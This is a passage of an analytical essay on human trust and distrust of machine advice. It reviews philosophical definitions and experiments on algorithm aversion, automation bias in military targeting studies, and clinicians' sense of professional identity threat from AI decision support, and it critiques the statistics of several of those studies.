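Apparent distrust of a machine may therefore be overconfidence. Suppose the operator in the earlier 100-case example, who would be right in 80 cases alone, knows that the system is right in 90 but believes their own figure is 95. They will override the system because they overestimate themselves, not because they distrust it. They need to see their own results, since they already judge the system correctly and better information about it would not help.

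In Lee's fourth experiment, operators checked automation more often when they did not trust it. How often people check may therefore show distrust that a record of which controller was on would not show, such as when an operator leaves the automatic controller running but keeps looking at the gauge.

### Three people and one tool

In *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014), the philosopher Katherine Hawley proposed that to distrust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it, but not to rely on them to meet it. To trust them is to believe that they have that commitment and to rely on them to meet it.

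Distrust differs from ordinary non-reliance because it applies only when someone has a commitment to act. Hawley (2015), in *Featured Philosop-her*, gives the example of a colleague who fails to remind you about a meeting. If she had no obligation to remind you, her failure does not show that she is untrustworthy. You were wrong to trust her to do it, but it would have been equally wrong to distrust her.

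Tallant (2017), in *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust*, objects to Hawley's definition of distrust because people decline to rely on others for many reasons. A shopper knows that an online retailer will keep its promise to deliver by Christmas, but buys the present from a local shop to support local business. Hawley's definition wrongly counts this as distrust. For Tallant, distrust also requires that the person holds back because they doubt whether they can rely on the other party. Tallant also widens trust to include people who are not currently relying on someone but believe that they could.

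Hawley was writing about people, and thinks that nobody trusts a bookshelf in any rich sense, since a shelf has no commitments. But a supplier can commit itself to a tool that identifies vehicles correctly, which is enough to try the definitions on three imaginary soldiers who all know of that commitment:

- An analyst sees a school bus on clear daylight video and doesn't bother to read the tool's label, though she expects it to be right.
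- A lieutenant thinks the tool is often wrong, but has orders to act on its labels and does so.
- A sergeant trusts the tool, but a vehicle is coming towards him and he has no time to look at the screen.

| Person | Acts on the tool's output? | Expects it to be right? | Hawley's definition | Tallant's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | No | Yes | Distrust | Trust |
| Lieutenant | Yes | No | Trust | Trust |
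| Sergeant | No | Yes | Distrust | Trust |

If relying means acting on the output, Hawley's definition misclassifies all three people. Tallant's version classifies the analyst and the sergeant correctly, but still counts the lieutenant as trusting a tool he expects to fail. Hawley could answer that relying on someone means acting on the supposition that they will do what they should, and that the lieutenant does not suppose this about the tool. Her definition would then classify the lieutenant correctly, but reliance would be partly a state of mind, which nobody can observe. It is simpler to use "reliance" only for behaviour and define distrust as a negative expectation.

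Lee and Moray's comparison easily explains the analyst's case, since she is surer of her own eyes than of any software. It explains the other two less well, because someone else made the lieutenant's choice for him, and the sergeant might have preferred the tool's judgement to his own if he could have got it.

The tool's usage log would be misleading about all of them, because it would show the lieutenant, the only one who distrusts the tool, as its only user. Asking what they would do in different circumstances is a better way to find out what they think. The analyst would read the label in fog, and the sergeant would read it if given another minute. The lieutenant would stop using the tool as soon as his orders allowed.

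### Warranted and unwarranted distrust

The lieutenant may well be right. Scharowski and colleagues, following the computer scientist Alon Jacovi and others, call distrust warranted when a system is untrustworthy and unwarranted otherwise. They argue that explanations of how an AI works should increase distrust of bad systems as well as trust in good ones. Researchers have paid less attention to distrust, and a review that Scharowski and colleagues cite found that only 6% of papers on how people interact with AI measured it.

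Distrust can also be correct by luck. An officer who distrusts an image-recognition tool because he dislikes the company that made it will be right where the tool performs badly, but he will be just as suspicious where it is excellent. To be useful, distrust has to change with evidence of how well the system performs the task.

Even warranted distrust is not always a reason to reject a tool's advice. Suppose a tool is right in only 60 cases out of 100, and its operator, working alone in poor visibility, would be right in 55. If the operator can't tell which answers are wrong and has no other source, following the tool is still the better policy. The operator should then act on the distrust by taking precautions, such as asking for a second sensor or delaying irreversible actions.

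### After the machine makes a mistake

Much distrust of machines starts with an error. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which university students judged whether pictures of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier, with an automated aid also giving an answer. The students at first assumed the aid was reliable. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the experimenters had explained why the aid might err. The explanation made them trust and rely on the aid more, even when it did not deserve it.

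*Building Trust in Highly Automated and Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) reviews research showing that even errors that don't harm a system's overall performance reduce trust, but that people who know the system's limits beforehand keep most of their trust. The review credits good calibration, but Dzindolet's students show that trust can also survive mistakes because people have a plausible excuse for them.

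A sharp loss of trust after one mistake can be rational. Suppose a new user thinks a tool is equally likely to be 99% or 80% accurate. An 80% accurate tool makes errors 20 times as often as a 99% accurate one, so after seeing one error, the user should put the chance that the tool is 99% accurate at about 5%. The accuracy they expect falls from 89.5% to about 81%. Whether they should stop using the tool depends on how well they would do without it.

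In five experiments reported in *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to forecast either how well business students would do or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. Participants chose whether their cash bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's, usually their own. Only some of them had seen the model's forecasts alongside the true results before choosing.

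Human forecasters made 15–29% more error than the model in forecasts about the students and 90–97% more in forecasts about the airline passengers. In the first experiment, most participants who had not seen the model perform chose it, but only about a quarter of those who had seen it perform chose it. Many rejected the model even after watching it beat the human forecasts. Participants also lost confidence more quickly in the model than in a person who had made the same mistake.

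The calculation about the new user can't justify rejecting the model here, because the alternative was worse and many participants had seen that. They seem to have judged the model more strictly than themselves. In later experiments, the same researchers found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts slightly.

### When people prefer the algorithm

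Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, reported what looks like the opposite result. In one of their experiments, participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received an estimate of 163 pounds, and could revise their guess. Some heard that the estimate came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. The experimenters then calculated the weight that each participant gave to the advice:

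weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

A score of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. The average was 0.45 when the advice was attributed to an algorithm and 0.30 when it was attributed to other people. Someone whose first guess was 20 pounds away from the advice would move 9 pounds towards it in the first case and 6 in the second. In both groups, participants gave more weight to their own first guess than to the advice.

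The two sets of experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and most participants in Dietvorst's first experiment who had not seen the model perform also chose it. The human alternative also differed. Logg and colleagues compared advice from an algorithm with advice from strangers, and the preference for algorithms weakened when participants chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. This fits Lee and Moray's finding, since people who rate an algorithm above a stranger may still rate themselves above both. Logg and colleagues also found that national security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, which made them less accurate.

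Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the wider disagreement in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, a meta-analysis of 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. They propose that people prefer AI to humans when they think it is more capable and don't think the decision needs to account for individual circumstances. Where both conditions held, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations, a small effect. Elsewhere they preferred humans by 0.50, a moderate one. Guessing a weight from a photograph meets both conditions more easily than choosing a treatment for a patient, who may feel that their case is unique.

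This pattern explains differences between tasks better than it explains the reversal in Dietvorst's experiments, where the task stayed the same and only participants' experience of the model changed. Seeing errors may make people think the AI is less capable, which would fit the theory, but in some cases participants still preferred the human after watching the model do better. People can also prefer a human without distrusting the machine. For example, a patient may expect an AI to get the diagnosis right and still want to hear it from a doctor.

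### Distrust of people as a reason to use AI

In *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) claim that distrust of humans might push people towards machines if they compare a machine with the human alternative. They gave 55 Colombian psychology and nursing students 30 situations, such as wanting revenge on someone or needing to know when the light bulb was invented. For each, the students chose an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest as their guide. They chose adults 35% of the time and AI 28%, and turned to AI mainly for facts.

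Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas then tried to predict who would choose AI in three situations where it was the favourite. Students who reported less trust in priests, peers and adults were more likely to pick it. The researchers call this "deferred trust", in which distrust of people leads someone to rely instead on a machine that seems more neutral or competent.

The evidence is much weaker than the title suggests. The three models scored between 0.54 and 0.63 on a standard measure of how well a model separates those who chose AI from those who didn't, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The paper emphasises average precision, on which the models scored above 0.86, but that measure is bound to be high when most people make the choice being predicted. A correlation among 55 students also can't show that distrust of people caused anything. The questionnaire asked how much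 students trusted each kind of person, so a low score for priests may have meant that a student actively distrusted them or simply didn't know any.

Studies by McGrath and colleagues partly test whether distrust of people generally produces trust in AI. If it did, participants who trusted other humans less should have trusted AI more. Instead, how readily they trusted other humans was mostly unrelated to how much they trusted a particular AI system, and the few clear links were positive. But those participants rated an AI on its own, whereas the Colombian students chose between an AI and a person. A student who has little trust in chatbots may still prefer one to a priest when asking for advice on revenge.

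## Whether military personnel follow machine advice too much or too little

Most of the experiments on algorithm aversion and appreciation tested students or members of the public, on matters such as airline passengers and body weight. Soldiers may behave differently, and writers on military AI make opposite predictions about them.

Some predict that soldiers will become the rubber stamps that the ICRC warned about. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, complains that legal and ethical scholars repeat this prediction so often, and with so little evidence, that it risks becoming conventional wisdom. Still, there are reasons to expect it. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, point out that people avoid mental effort where they can. They also describe "moral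 buffering", in which a person defers to a machine partly to share the blame with it. Kahn and colleagues add that fast-moving battles may push officers to hand over decisions, and that the average officer may know too little about AI to see its risks.

The opposite prediction is that soldiers will reject machine advice because mistakes can kill people. Shereshevsky cites research suggesting that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the risks are high. Dobos and colleagues suggest that soldiers may give the advice so little weight that it changes nothing, a possibility both camps overlook.

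Four recent experiments seem to give four different answers on whether military personnel follow machine advice too much or too little. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what participants could check for themselves and in how the researchers counted.

### Advice that people could check

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones in pictures. The cadets compared each picture with a guide to the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five pictures with feedback, then judged ten more, with parts of the aircraft hidden and 10 or 7 seconds for each. After most answers they received a second opinion and could change their answer. The experimenters varied at random whether this opinion was right, whether it came from an AI or a human analyst, and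 whether they described the source as extensively tested or still in testing. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under with some university education, drawn from an earlier nine-country study of the public.

The main results come from the five easier pictures, which showed everything needed for a correct answer. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for civilians. They rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials, compared with 45.1% for civilians. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias than the civilians but no less prone to algorithm aversion.

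These percentages probably understate how often people followed wrong advice. The 3.9% is 20 cases out of 516, which appears to be the number of all easy trials with AI advice. About half of those trials don't belong in the calculation because the advice was right. A separate statistical model of only the trials with wrong advice gave rates of 8.3% and 18.2%. Even these figures understate how easily people were misled, because they include trials in which the wrong advice matched a person's first answer and so couldn't change it. If both groups' first answers were as accurate in the easy trials as in practice, cadets gave up a correct answer about 10% of the time when wrong advice contradicted it, and civilians about 35%.

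| Trials counted | Cadets who followed wrong AI advice | Civilians who followed wrong AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| All easy trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Only those with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Only those with wrong advice after a correct first answer (rough estimate) | 10% | 35% |

The figures for rejecting correct advice have a worse problem, because they seem to include everyone who kept their first answer, even when that answer was right and the AI had agreed with it. About 258 of the cadets' 516 trials should have come with correct advice, and Kahn and colleagues count 229 of these (89%) as algorithm aversion. Cadets can't have disagreed with correct advice that often, since they got 77% of the practice pictures right unaided.

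It isn't possible to remove those people exactly, because the result depends heavily on how often cadets were right at first. If they were right 60% of the time, they refused to correct about 72% of the mistakes the AI pointed out, but if they were right 85% of the time, they refused to correct only about 25%. The two groups may therefore have differed greatly in aversion despite their nearly identical scores. Kahn and colleagues also conclude that participants were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice, but that comparison uses the same counts.

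The finding that cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians is better supported, but the reason may be that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. Civilians scored 52% in practice, when guessing between the two possible answers would average 50%. Someone who is guessing has no reason to prefer their own answer to the advice. A difference between the groups remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five pictures are too few to measure skill well. Guessing on five pictures would produce scores with a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points, and the civilians' scores had one of 25, so most of the variation that the model adjusted for among civilians was probably luck.

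The groups also differed in when they took part. The civilians did so in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time many more people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task doesn't depend on technological knowledge and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. That is reasonable for recognising an aircraft's tail, but three years of using chatbots could have made people more or less willing to accept an AI's advice. The cadets were also mostly men (72%, against 43% of the civilians) and all attended one selective academy, where fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. Kahn and colleagues suspect that military training explains the cadets' results, but accept that they can't prove it.

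The cadets' trust in AI does not explain their behaviour. On a trust questionnaire scored from 0 to 1, they averaged 0.61 and the civilians 0.59, and individual scores did not predict who would follow wrong advice. The two groups did differ on some questions. Civilians who thought AI more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed. But cadets were more likely than civilians to find AI exciting.

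Keeping one's first answer doesn't show distrust either, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. A cadet may have been more confident in what they saw, like some of Lee and Moray's operators, who took over from a controller they trusted. Cadets changed their answers about as often after advice from an AI (6.5% of the time) as after advice from a human analyst (6.1%). The experimenters' description of the source made more difference. Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the source was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, while civilians responded almost the same way to both. Asking how well a system has been tested is a good habit, but the description was useless in this experiment because the experimenters had decided at random whether the advice would be right.

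Dobos and colleagues showed 81 Australian officer cadets 12 video clips each, about 20 seconds long. The cadets played a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team, with orders to fire only on "positive identification of hostile intent", and clicked a mouse to shoot. In each clip a stranger appeared with either a weapon or something harmless, such as a phone. Some clips carried labels like those that image-recognition software produces, half of them deliberately wrong, but the cadets could also rely on their own eyes. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to how often the cadets made the right decision.

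*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, the fuller account by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes two rounds of testing. When the labels had no apparent effect on the first 54 cadets, the researchers suspected that the video was too clear for anyone to need them, so they darkened and blurred the clips for the other 27. Correct decisions fell from 77.6% to 69.4%, but the labels still had no significant effect.

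The sample was too small to rule out effects that would matter in a war. In one set of blurred clips, the team estimated that a cadet facing a uniformed person with a rifle had an 87.3% chance of deciding correctly with a wrong label on the screen and a 69.6% chance with no label. An 18-point gap would matter a great deal to the soldiers the gunner was protecting, but it was not statistically significant, and it may be due to chance, since wrong labels should not help. That set had only about 54 decisions for each kind of labelling. By a rough calculation, a real difference would have had to exceed 20 percentage points for the team to have an 80% chance of detecting it, or be around 15 points with the clear clips. The experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as the 10-point gap between West Point cadets and civilians in the model of wrong advice.

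The Australian cadets were also less reliable than they thought. Some clips showed a person with an oddly shaped camera instead of a rifle. Switching from the rifle to the camera cut the estimated chance of a correct decision from 93.7% to 32.1% in the clear clips, and to about 20% in the blurred ones. Cadets usually shot the person holding the camera, and they remained confident in their decisions even when they were wrong.

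Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nonetheless describe the cadets as hesitant to fire, because they reportedly held fire in 96.1% of the cases where they should have. That is impossible if they shot most of the people with cameras. The figure makes sense as the share of decisions to hold fire that were correct, which would mean the cadets were too quick to shoot. A reliable label could have prevented many of those mistaken shootings.

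These labels were wrong half the time, however, so ignoring them was reasonable and was not algorithm aversion. The researchers had told the cadets that labels might be wrong, and many cadets said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest making the labels 80% reliable in future experiments, which would be a much better test of algorithm aversion.

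### Advice that people could not check

Participants deferred far more often when they had to rely on memory alone. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested 135 students in a laboratory and 423 American adults online. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a tick for enemies or a wavy line for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried.

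A robot then agreed or disagreed, and the participant could change the answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. To make participants take the task seriously, the experimenters showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. They also told participants that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so that never firing was not a safe choice.

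The robot disagreed at random half the time, whatever the right answer was, but participants didn't know this. When it disagreed, students changed their answers 58.3% of the time and online participants 67.3%. Almost everyone kept their answer when it agreed. Decisions about whether to kill followed a similar pattern. Students' first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but their accuracy fell to 53.8% after the robot disagreed. Online participants' accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%.

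Changing an answer was usually a mistake. If a student is right 72% of the time and a robot disagrees at random, the robot can be right in only about 28% of its disagreements. The students couldn't work this out, because they never learned the correct answers and couldn't look at the symbol again. Even a perfect robot would have disagreed on about three trials in 12, so six disagreements were not a strong sign that something was wrong.

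Participants acted sensibly given what they believed about the robot. It had told them that it was fallible but programmed to process this kind of imagery, and online participants rated its ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Participants were more likely to keep an answer when they had been confident in it. Students who changed their answers were no more confident afterwards, averaging about 48 out of 100. They seem to have accepted the robot's opinion as slightly better than their own weak memory. Holbrook and colleagues call this "overtrust". The term fits because the advice was so bad, but the participants' mistake was judging the robot competent.

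The robot's appearance made little difference. People changed their minds in 67.9% of disagreements with a humanoid robot that had facial expressions, and in 65.1% of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed its advice in a text box. The experiment had no human adviser, so it can't show that people deferred because the adviser was a machine. In the West Point experiment, AI and human advice had nearly the same effect, and the participants in this one might have deferred just as readily to a confident human stranger.

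Holbrook and colleagues stress that their research was not a realistic model of military work, and they recommend repeating it with soldiers, police and emergency medical staff. A trained image analyst would not normally have to remember a symbol that had vanished. But an analyst reading a risk score based on thousands of phone records, like the participants, can't reconstruct the evidence or immediately check whether the score is right.

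### Machine intelligence against human intelligence

In the two largest experiments, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* as *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants judged possible strikes using intelligence from either an AI system or human analysts. The team's earlier project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, had left open which source military personnel would prefer, because they might see AI as more objective but might also worry about its limitations and about who would answer for its mistakes.

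Shereshevsky reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a machine, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The gap disappeared when the researchers gave participants more detailed information. The abstract, which the security expert Bruce Schneier reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (2026), calls the result "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion".

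Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's account gives the size of the gap, and there can be "strong evidence" of a small difference. Suppose each experiment had about 1,000 participants, half of them judging AI intelligence and half human intelligence, and each made one decision. A gap of only about six percentage points would be statistically significant. Commanders would want to know whether AI intelligence lowered approvals by six in 100 or by 30 in 100.

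The results also can't show whether participants approved the right number of strikes. If, for example, they had approved 70% of strikes based on human intelligence and 60% of those based on AI, when only 40% deserved approval, they would have been averse to AI compared with humans but still approved too many strikes of both kinds. When Shereshevsky says there was no evidence of automation bias, the safest reading is that participants did not defer to the machine more than to people.

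According to the abstract, features explaining the AI's output led to more thoughtful evaluations. But explanations can also increase reliance on advice that doesn't deserve it, as they did for Dzindolet's students searching for camouflaged soldiers. A commenter on Schneier's post, citing figures in the paper, describes the explanatory data as a feature of the second experiment. If the first experiment had none, the comparison is between two separate experiments, and some other difference between them might have closed the gap. Another commenter wondered whether personnel were more careful because researchers were observing them.

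The preference for humans when collateral damage was high may reflect doubts about the machine's moral judgement more than its accuracy. Deciding whether a target is worth the expected civilian deaths takes moral judgement as well as good intelligence. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical military decisions, found doubts of this kind among people advised by a robot. One participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Another considered the system "useful for intel" but did not particularly trust its advice. Nobody described following the robot blindly, but this is weak evidence against rubber-stamping because few people would describe their own behaviour that way.

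### Why the experiments disagree

| Experiment | Could participants check the advice? | How often was it right? | What did the researchers measure? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Point (Kahn and colleagues) | Yes, in the easy trials, against a guide | About half the time | Whether people changed their answers | Cadets seldom followed wrong advice |
| Australia (Dobos and colleagues) | Yes, by watching the video | Half the time, when there was a label | Whether the decision to shoot or hold fire was correct | No detectable effect |
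| United States (Holbrook and colleagues) | No, the symbol had disappeared | Half the time | Whether people changed their answers after a disagreement | They usually did |
| Israel (Shereshevsky) | Only from the detail supplied | Not part of the comparison | Approval of strikes, by source of intelligence | Fewer approvals with AI, until participants had more detail |

The studies disagree partly because they calculate their percentages differently. Holbrook's participants changed their answers in 58% or 67% of the trials in which the robot disagreed with them. West Point cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all easy trials with AI advice. The closest West Point equivalents to Holbrook's figures are the rough estimates of 10% for cadets and 35% for civilians, so the civilians in the two experiments did not differ so much.

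Whether people could check the machine's advice probably explains much of the remaining variation. People with a guide or a clear video in front of them mostly relied on what they saw, while people with a fading memory mostly accepted the robot's judgement. The Israeli result is harder to explain this way, because participants had little means of checking when information was sparse, yet they favoured intelligence from a human analyst over the machine's. This may be because they were comparing sources of information, while Holbrook's participants were choosing between a robot and their own uncertain memory.

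No experiment has given soldiers identical advice with and without a way to verify it, which would isolate the effect of checking. The Australian experiment with blurred clips came closest. Cadets said that the labels affected them more when the picture was poor, and they reported a harmful effect in 45.2% of responses to wrong labels in the blurred clips, compared with 34.2% in the clear ones. Their decisions showed no such change, but a change would have been hard to detect with 27 cadets.

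High stakes do not reliably make people reject machine advice. Holbrook and colleagues did more than most experimenters to make participants think about dead children, and participants still deferred to the machine. The kind of harm may matter more than its severity. Holbrook's participants were more reluctant to change an answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, and the Israelis were particularly wary of AI when many bystanders might die. People may be more willing to accept a machine's advice to hold fire than its advice to attack. The Australians who shot people holding cameras were less cautious, but they believed they were protecting colleagues from someone a few steps away. All these deaths were imaginary, and nobody knows whether real ones would strengthen the pattern.

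The West Point, Australian and Holbrook experiments are also limited because their advice was right only about half the time, and no armed force would knowingly buy a system that inaccurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Soldiers are therefore most likely to stop checking after a system has been right hundreds of times in a row, which a session of ten or twelve trials can't reproduce. The rubber-stamp prediction is harder to dismiss as a result, since cadets who ignore bad labels in a laboratory may still approve a good system's output without checking it after six months in a headquarters.

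Experiments on individuals also leave out the effect of commanders' orders. Early reports about Israel's Lavender system described analysts approving targets within seconds. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong about the time available, and that the system's use reflected how confident Israeli commanders had decided analysts must be in a target. If commanders set that threshold too low, analysts could approve bad targets by following the rules, even if they didn't trust the software. Kahn and colleagues would not call that automation bias, because the mistake is in the procedure. They suggest studying it with experiments on whole teams.

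## Resentment and intimidation among people advised by machines

The experiments on cadets and students recorded how people used a machine's advice and how far they trusted it, but gave little evidence of whether they minded getting it. People can resent a system or feel intimidated by it without distrusting it. A doctor can think a system accurate and still resent having to use it, and an analyst can feel so outclassed by one that she stops offering her own opinion.

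### How the two attitudes differ from distrust

Resentment is hostility people feel because a system, or those who imposed it, seems to take away their standing, control or fair treatment. Intimidation is the feeling of being outclassed by a system, which leads people to defer to it or avoid it. Improving the system should reduce distrust, but it may leave resentment and intimidation unchanged or make them worse.

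| Attitude | Typical thought | Likely effect of making the system more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust | "It will probably get this wrong." | Less distrust, once people see the results |
| Resentment | "They had no right to put this over me." | Little change, or more resentment if people feel less needed |
| Intimidation | "It knows better than I do, so who am I to object?" | More intimidation |

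Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers measure "professional identity threat", the sense that something endangers a person's value or role at work. This feeling is a likely source of resentment but differs from it, since people can feel threatened without blaming anybody.

*AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* (Moldt, Festl-Wietek and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 medical students and 65 clinicians in Germany. On five-point scales, participants averaged 3.96 for expecting AI to improve practical matters such as diagnosis and 3.13 for identity threat. Those who expected more from AI felt slightly less threatened, but the link was not statistically significant. It should have been clear if feeling threatened only reflected a low opinion of the technology, although a sample this small does not rule out a modest link.

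A larger experiment had a similar result. In *Perceived Trust and Professional Identity Threat in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Ackerhans, Wehkamp and colleagues (2025) showed 292 people an imaginary program that predicted which hospital patients would develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Trust in the program was only weakly correlated with identity threat (−0.12), so differences in trust accounted for less than 2% of the differences in threat.

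### Whom people resent

It is not obvious that anyone can resent a machine. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson described resentment as a reaction to the ill will or indifference that other people show us. If someone treads on your hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if they had done it out of contempt, but you will probably resent only the contempt. Strawson thought resentment gives way when we learn that the person slipped, or that we cannot hold the offender, such as a very small child, to ordinary standards of regard for others.

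On Strawson's account, small children are not proper targets of resentment, and the same is permanently true of software. A doctor who swears at a prescribing alert may be frustrated, but the alert has shown her no disrespect. The hospital may have shown her disrespect by buying the software without asking its doctors, and so may the manager who counts how often each doctor overrides it.

People get angry with machines as if the machines had acted on purpose. Strawson's account of resentment can help identify what the anger is about. A doctor who is angry at her hospital's software might be just as angry if the hospital replaced it with a paper checklist and kept the same rules about following it. In that case, she resents the rules and whoever made them, and better software would not help.

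### Threatened standing

Radiologists, who interpret medical scans, were among the first doctors to hear that AI would replace them. *An international survey on AI in radiology* (Huisman, Ranschaert and colleagues, 2021) collected answers from 1,041 radiologists and trainees in 54 countries between April and July 2019. Asked whether AI endangered the diagnostic radiologist's job, 13% said yes and 25% said maybe. The paper adds these together and reports that 38% feared replacement.

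Counting everyone who answered yes or maybe overstates how many respondents expected to be replaced. Of those 401 people, 82% expected the job to change without disappearing. Only 65 respondents, about 6% of the whole sample, gave full or partial replacement as their reason. The sample may also be unrepresentative, since only 2.6% of the Italian radiological society's members took part, 2.2% of the French society's and 13.7% of the Dutch society's.

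Radiologists may worry more about losing status than about losing their jobs. *Conditional Acceptance and the Optimism–Knowledge Gap*, a 2026 review of Italian research, describes a survey in which 88.9% of radiologists were not afraid of losing their jobs to AI, but 60.3% saw a risk that their reputation would suffer compared with other doctors'. Even so, 77% were in favour of AI. *Health Care Professionals' Concerns About Medical AI and Psychological Barriers* (2025) covers a Swiss survey of 170 people in which students thought that AI might threaten radiologists, while the radiologists were more afraid of losing work to other specialties, because AI might help a surgeon or neurologist read a scan without them.

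Less experienced people feel more threatened. The students in Moldt's study scored about 0.7 standard deviations higher on identity threat than the clinicians, a fairly large gap, although both groups had similar expectations of AI. One explanation is that students have yet to acquire the skills that experienced doctors believe no machine can replace. Students also have most of their careers ahead of them, which gives AI more time to improve.

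### Lost control and monitoring

Jussupow, Spohrer and Heinzl (2022), in *Identity Threats as a Reason for Resistance to Artificial Intelligence*, tried to distinguish loss of standing from loss of control. Between 2017 and 2019 they asked 164 German medical students and 42 physicians to read about "Sherlock", a system modelled on IBM's Watson. A doctor would press a button in a patient's record and receive a one-page treatment recommendation with up to 40 pages of supporting explanation. Participants read that Sherlock agreed with the decisions of renowned cancer specialists 90% of the time, so they had little reason to think it incompetent.

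Participants then rated two kinds of threat. Threats to recognition concerned expertise and status, such as a lower place in the hospital hierarchy. Threats to capabilities concerned autonomy, influence over decisions and the ability to care for patients. When Jussupow and colleagues analyzed the two separately, each was associated with more resistance to the system. When they put both into one statistical model, a one-point rise in threats to capabilities was associated with about 0.40 points more resistance, while threats to recognition made almost no difference. People who felt their status was at risk did, however, feel worse about themselves.

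Control comes out ahead of status partly because of how the questions are worded. One control statement was a fear that doctors would have "less control over patient medical decisions". One resistance statement was "I do not want Sherlock to change the way I make clinical decisions." These are nearly the same complaint, so anyone who agrees with the first is likely to agree with the second. No status question overlaps as much with the resistance questions.

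Monitoring, a third source of resentment, has had less attention. Jussupow and colleagues included only one statement about it, which expressed a fear that non-doctors would watch doctors' decisions more closely, and they counted it as part of autonomy.

Ackerhans and colleagues came closer to testing this by randomly varying three features of an imaginary sepsis program: whether it explained its risk score, whether it gave detailed treatment advice, and whether the doctor had to sign to acknowledge the prediction and confirm the planned treatment. Requiring a signature made participants feel more threatened in their professional identity but had no detectable effect on their trust in the program.

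This is the clearest evidence that an institution's demands can cause trouble separately from doubts about a machine. It fits Strawson's account, because a hospital decides whether its doctors must sign. But the effect was small. The paper's correlations imply an average difference of about 0.17 points on a five-point scale, and the average level of threat was only 1.9, close to "disagree". Also, 95% of the participants were medical students, who had only read about signing, not done it under a real manager.

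A signature requirement makes the signer answerable for the outcome as well as monitoring them, and people may dislike being answerable more than being watched. The irritation may not last. Ackerhans and colleagues cite earlier research on electronic prescribing in which a signature requirement at first frustrated staff and made them prefer paper, but became less of an obstacle over time.

In the same experiment, explanations increased trust, and people with more trust felt slightly less threatened. But based on the statistical model, explanations may also have increased the threat directly, perhaps because they show a doctor how much of the job the program can do. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so explanations made no detectable overall difference to how threatened people felt.

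### Ground controllers and drones

The best-known military evidence concerns drones, and it is indirect because people fly drones remotely and the machine isn't advising anyone. In 2014 and early 2015, Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed and interviewed about 450 American joint terminal attack controllers, who direct air strikes from the ground, and joint fires observers, who help them. The researchers described hypothetical battles and asked which aircraft the troops would want overhead.

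63% of respondents preferred an aircraft with a pilot on board when both the aircrew and the ground troops were at high risk. Almost 90% did when the enemy was close and the risk of hitting friendly troops was high. In interviews, controllers said they would choose one piloted A-10 attack aircraft over ten remotely flown aircraft.

Macdonald and Schneider (2018), in *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, separate confidence, the belief that a drone can do the job, from trust, the willingness to use one. The controllers they surveyed wanted pilots who shared the danger. Some described drone pilots as coffee-drinking gamers whose distance from the fighting had cut their emotional ties to the troops. This is as close as the research comes to resentment in Strawson's sense, since the complaint is about how much somebody cares, but it is aimed at the remote crew, not the aircraft. It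 could also be distrust, if the controllers expected a pilot in no danger to make less effort. The survey measured only preferences, so it can't show whether the complaint was resentment or distrust.

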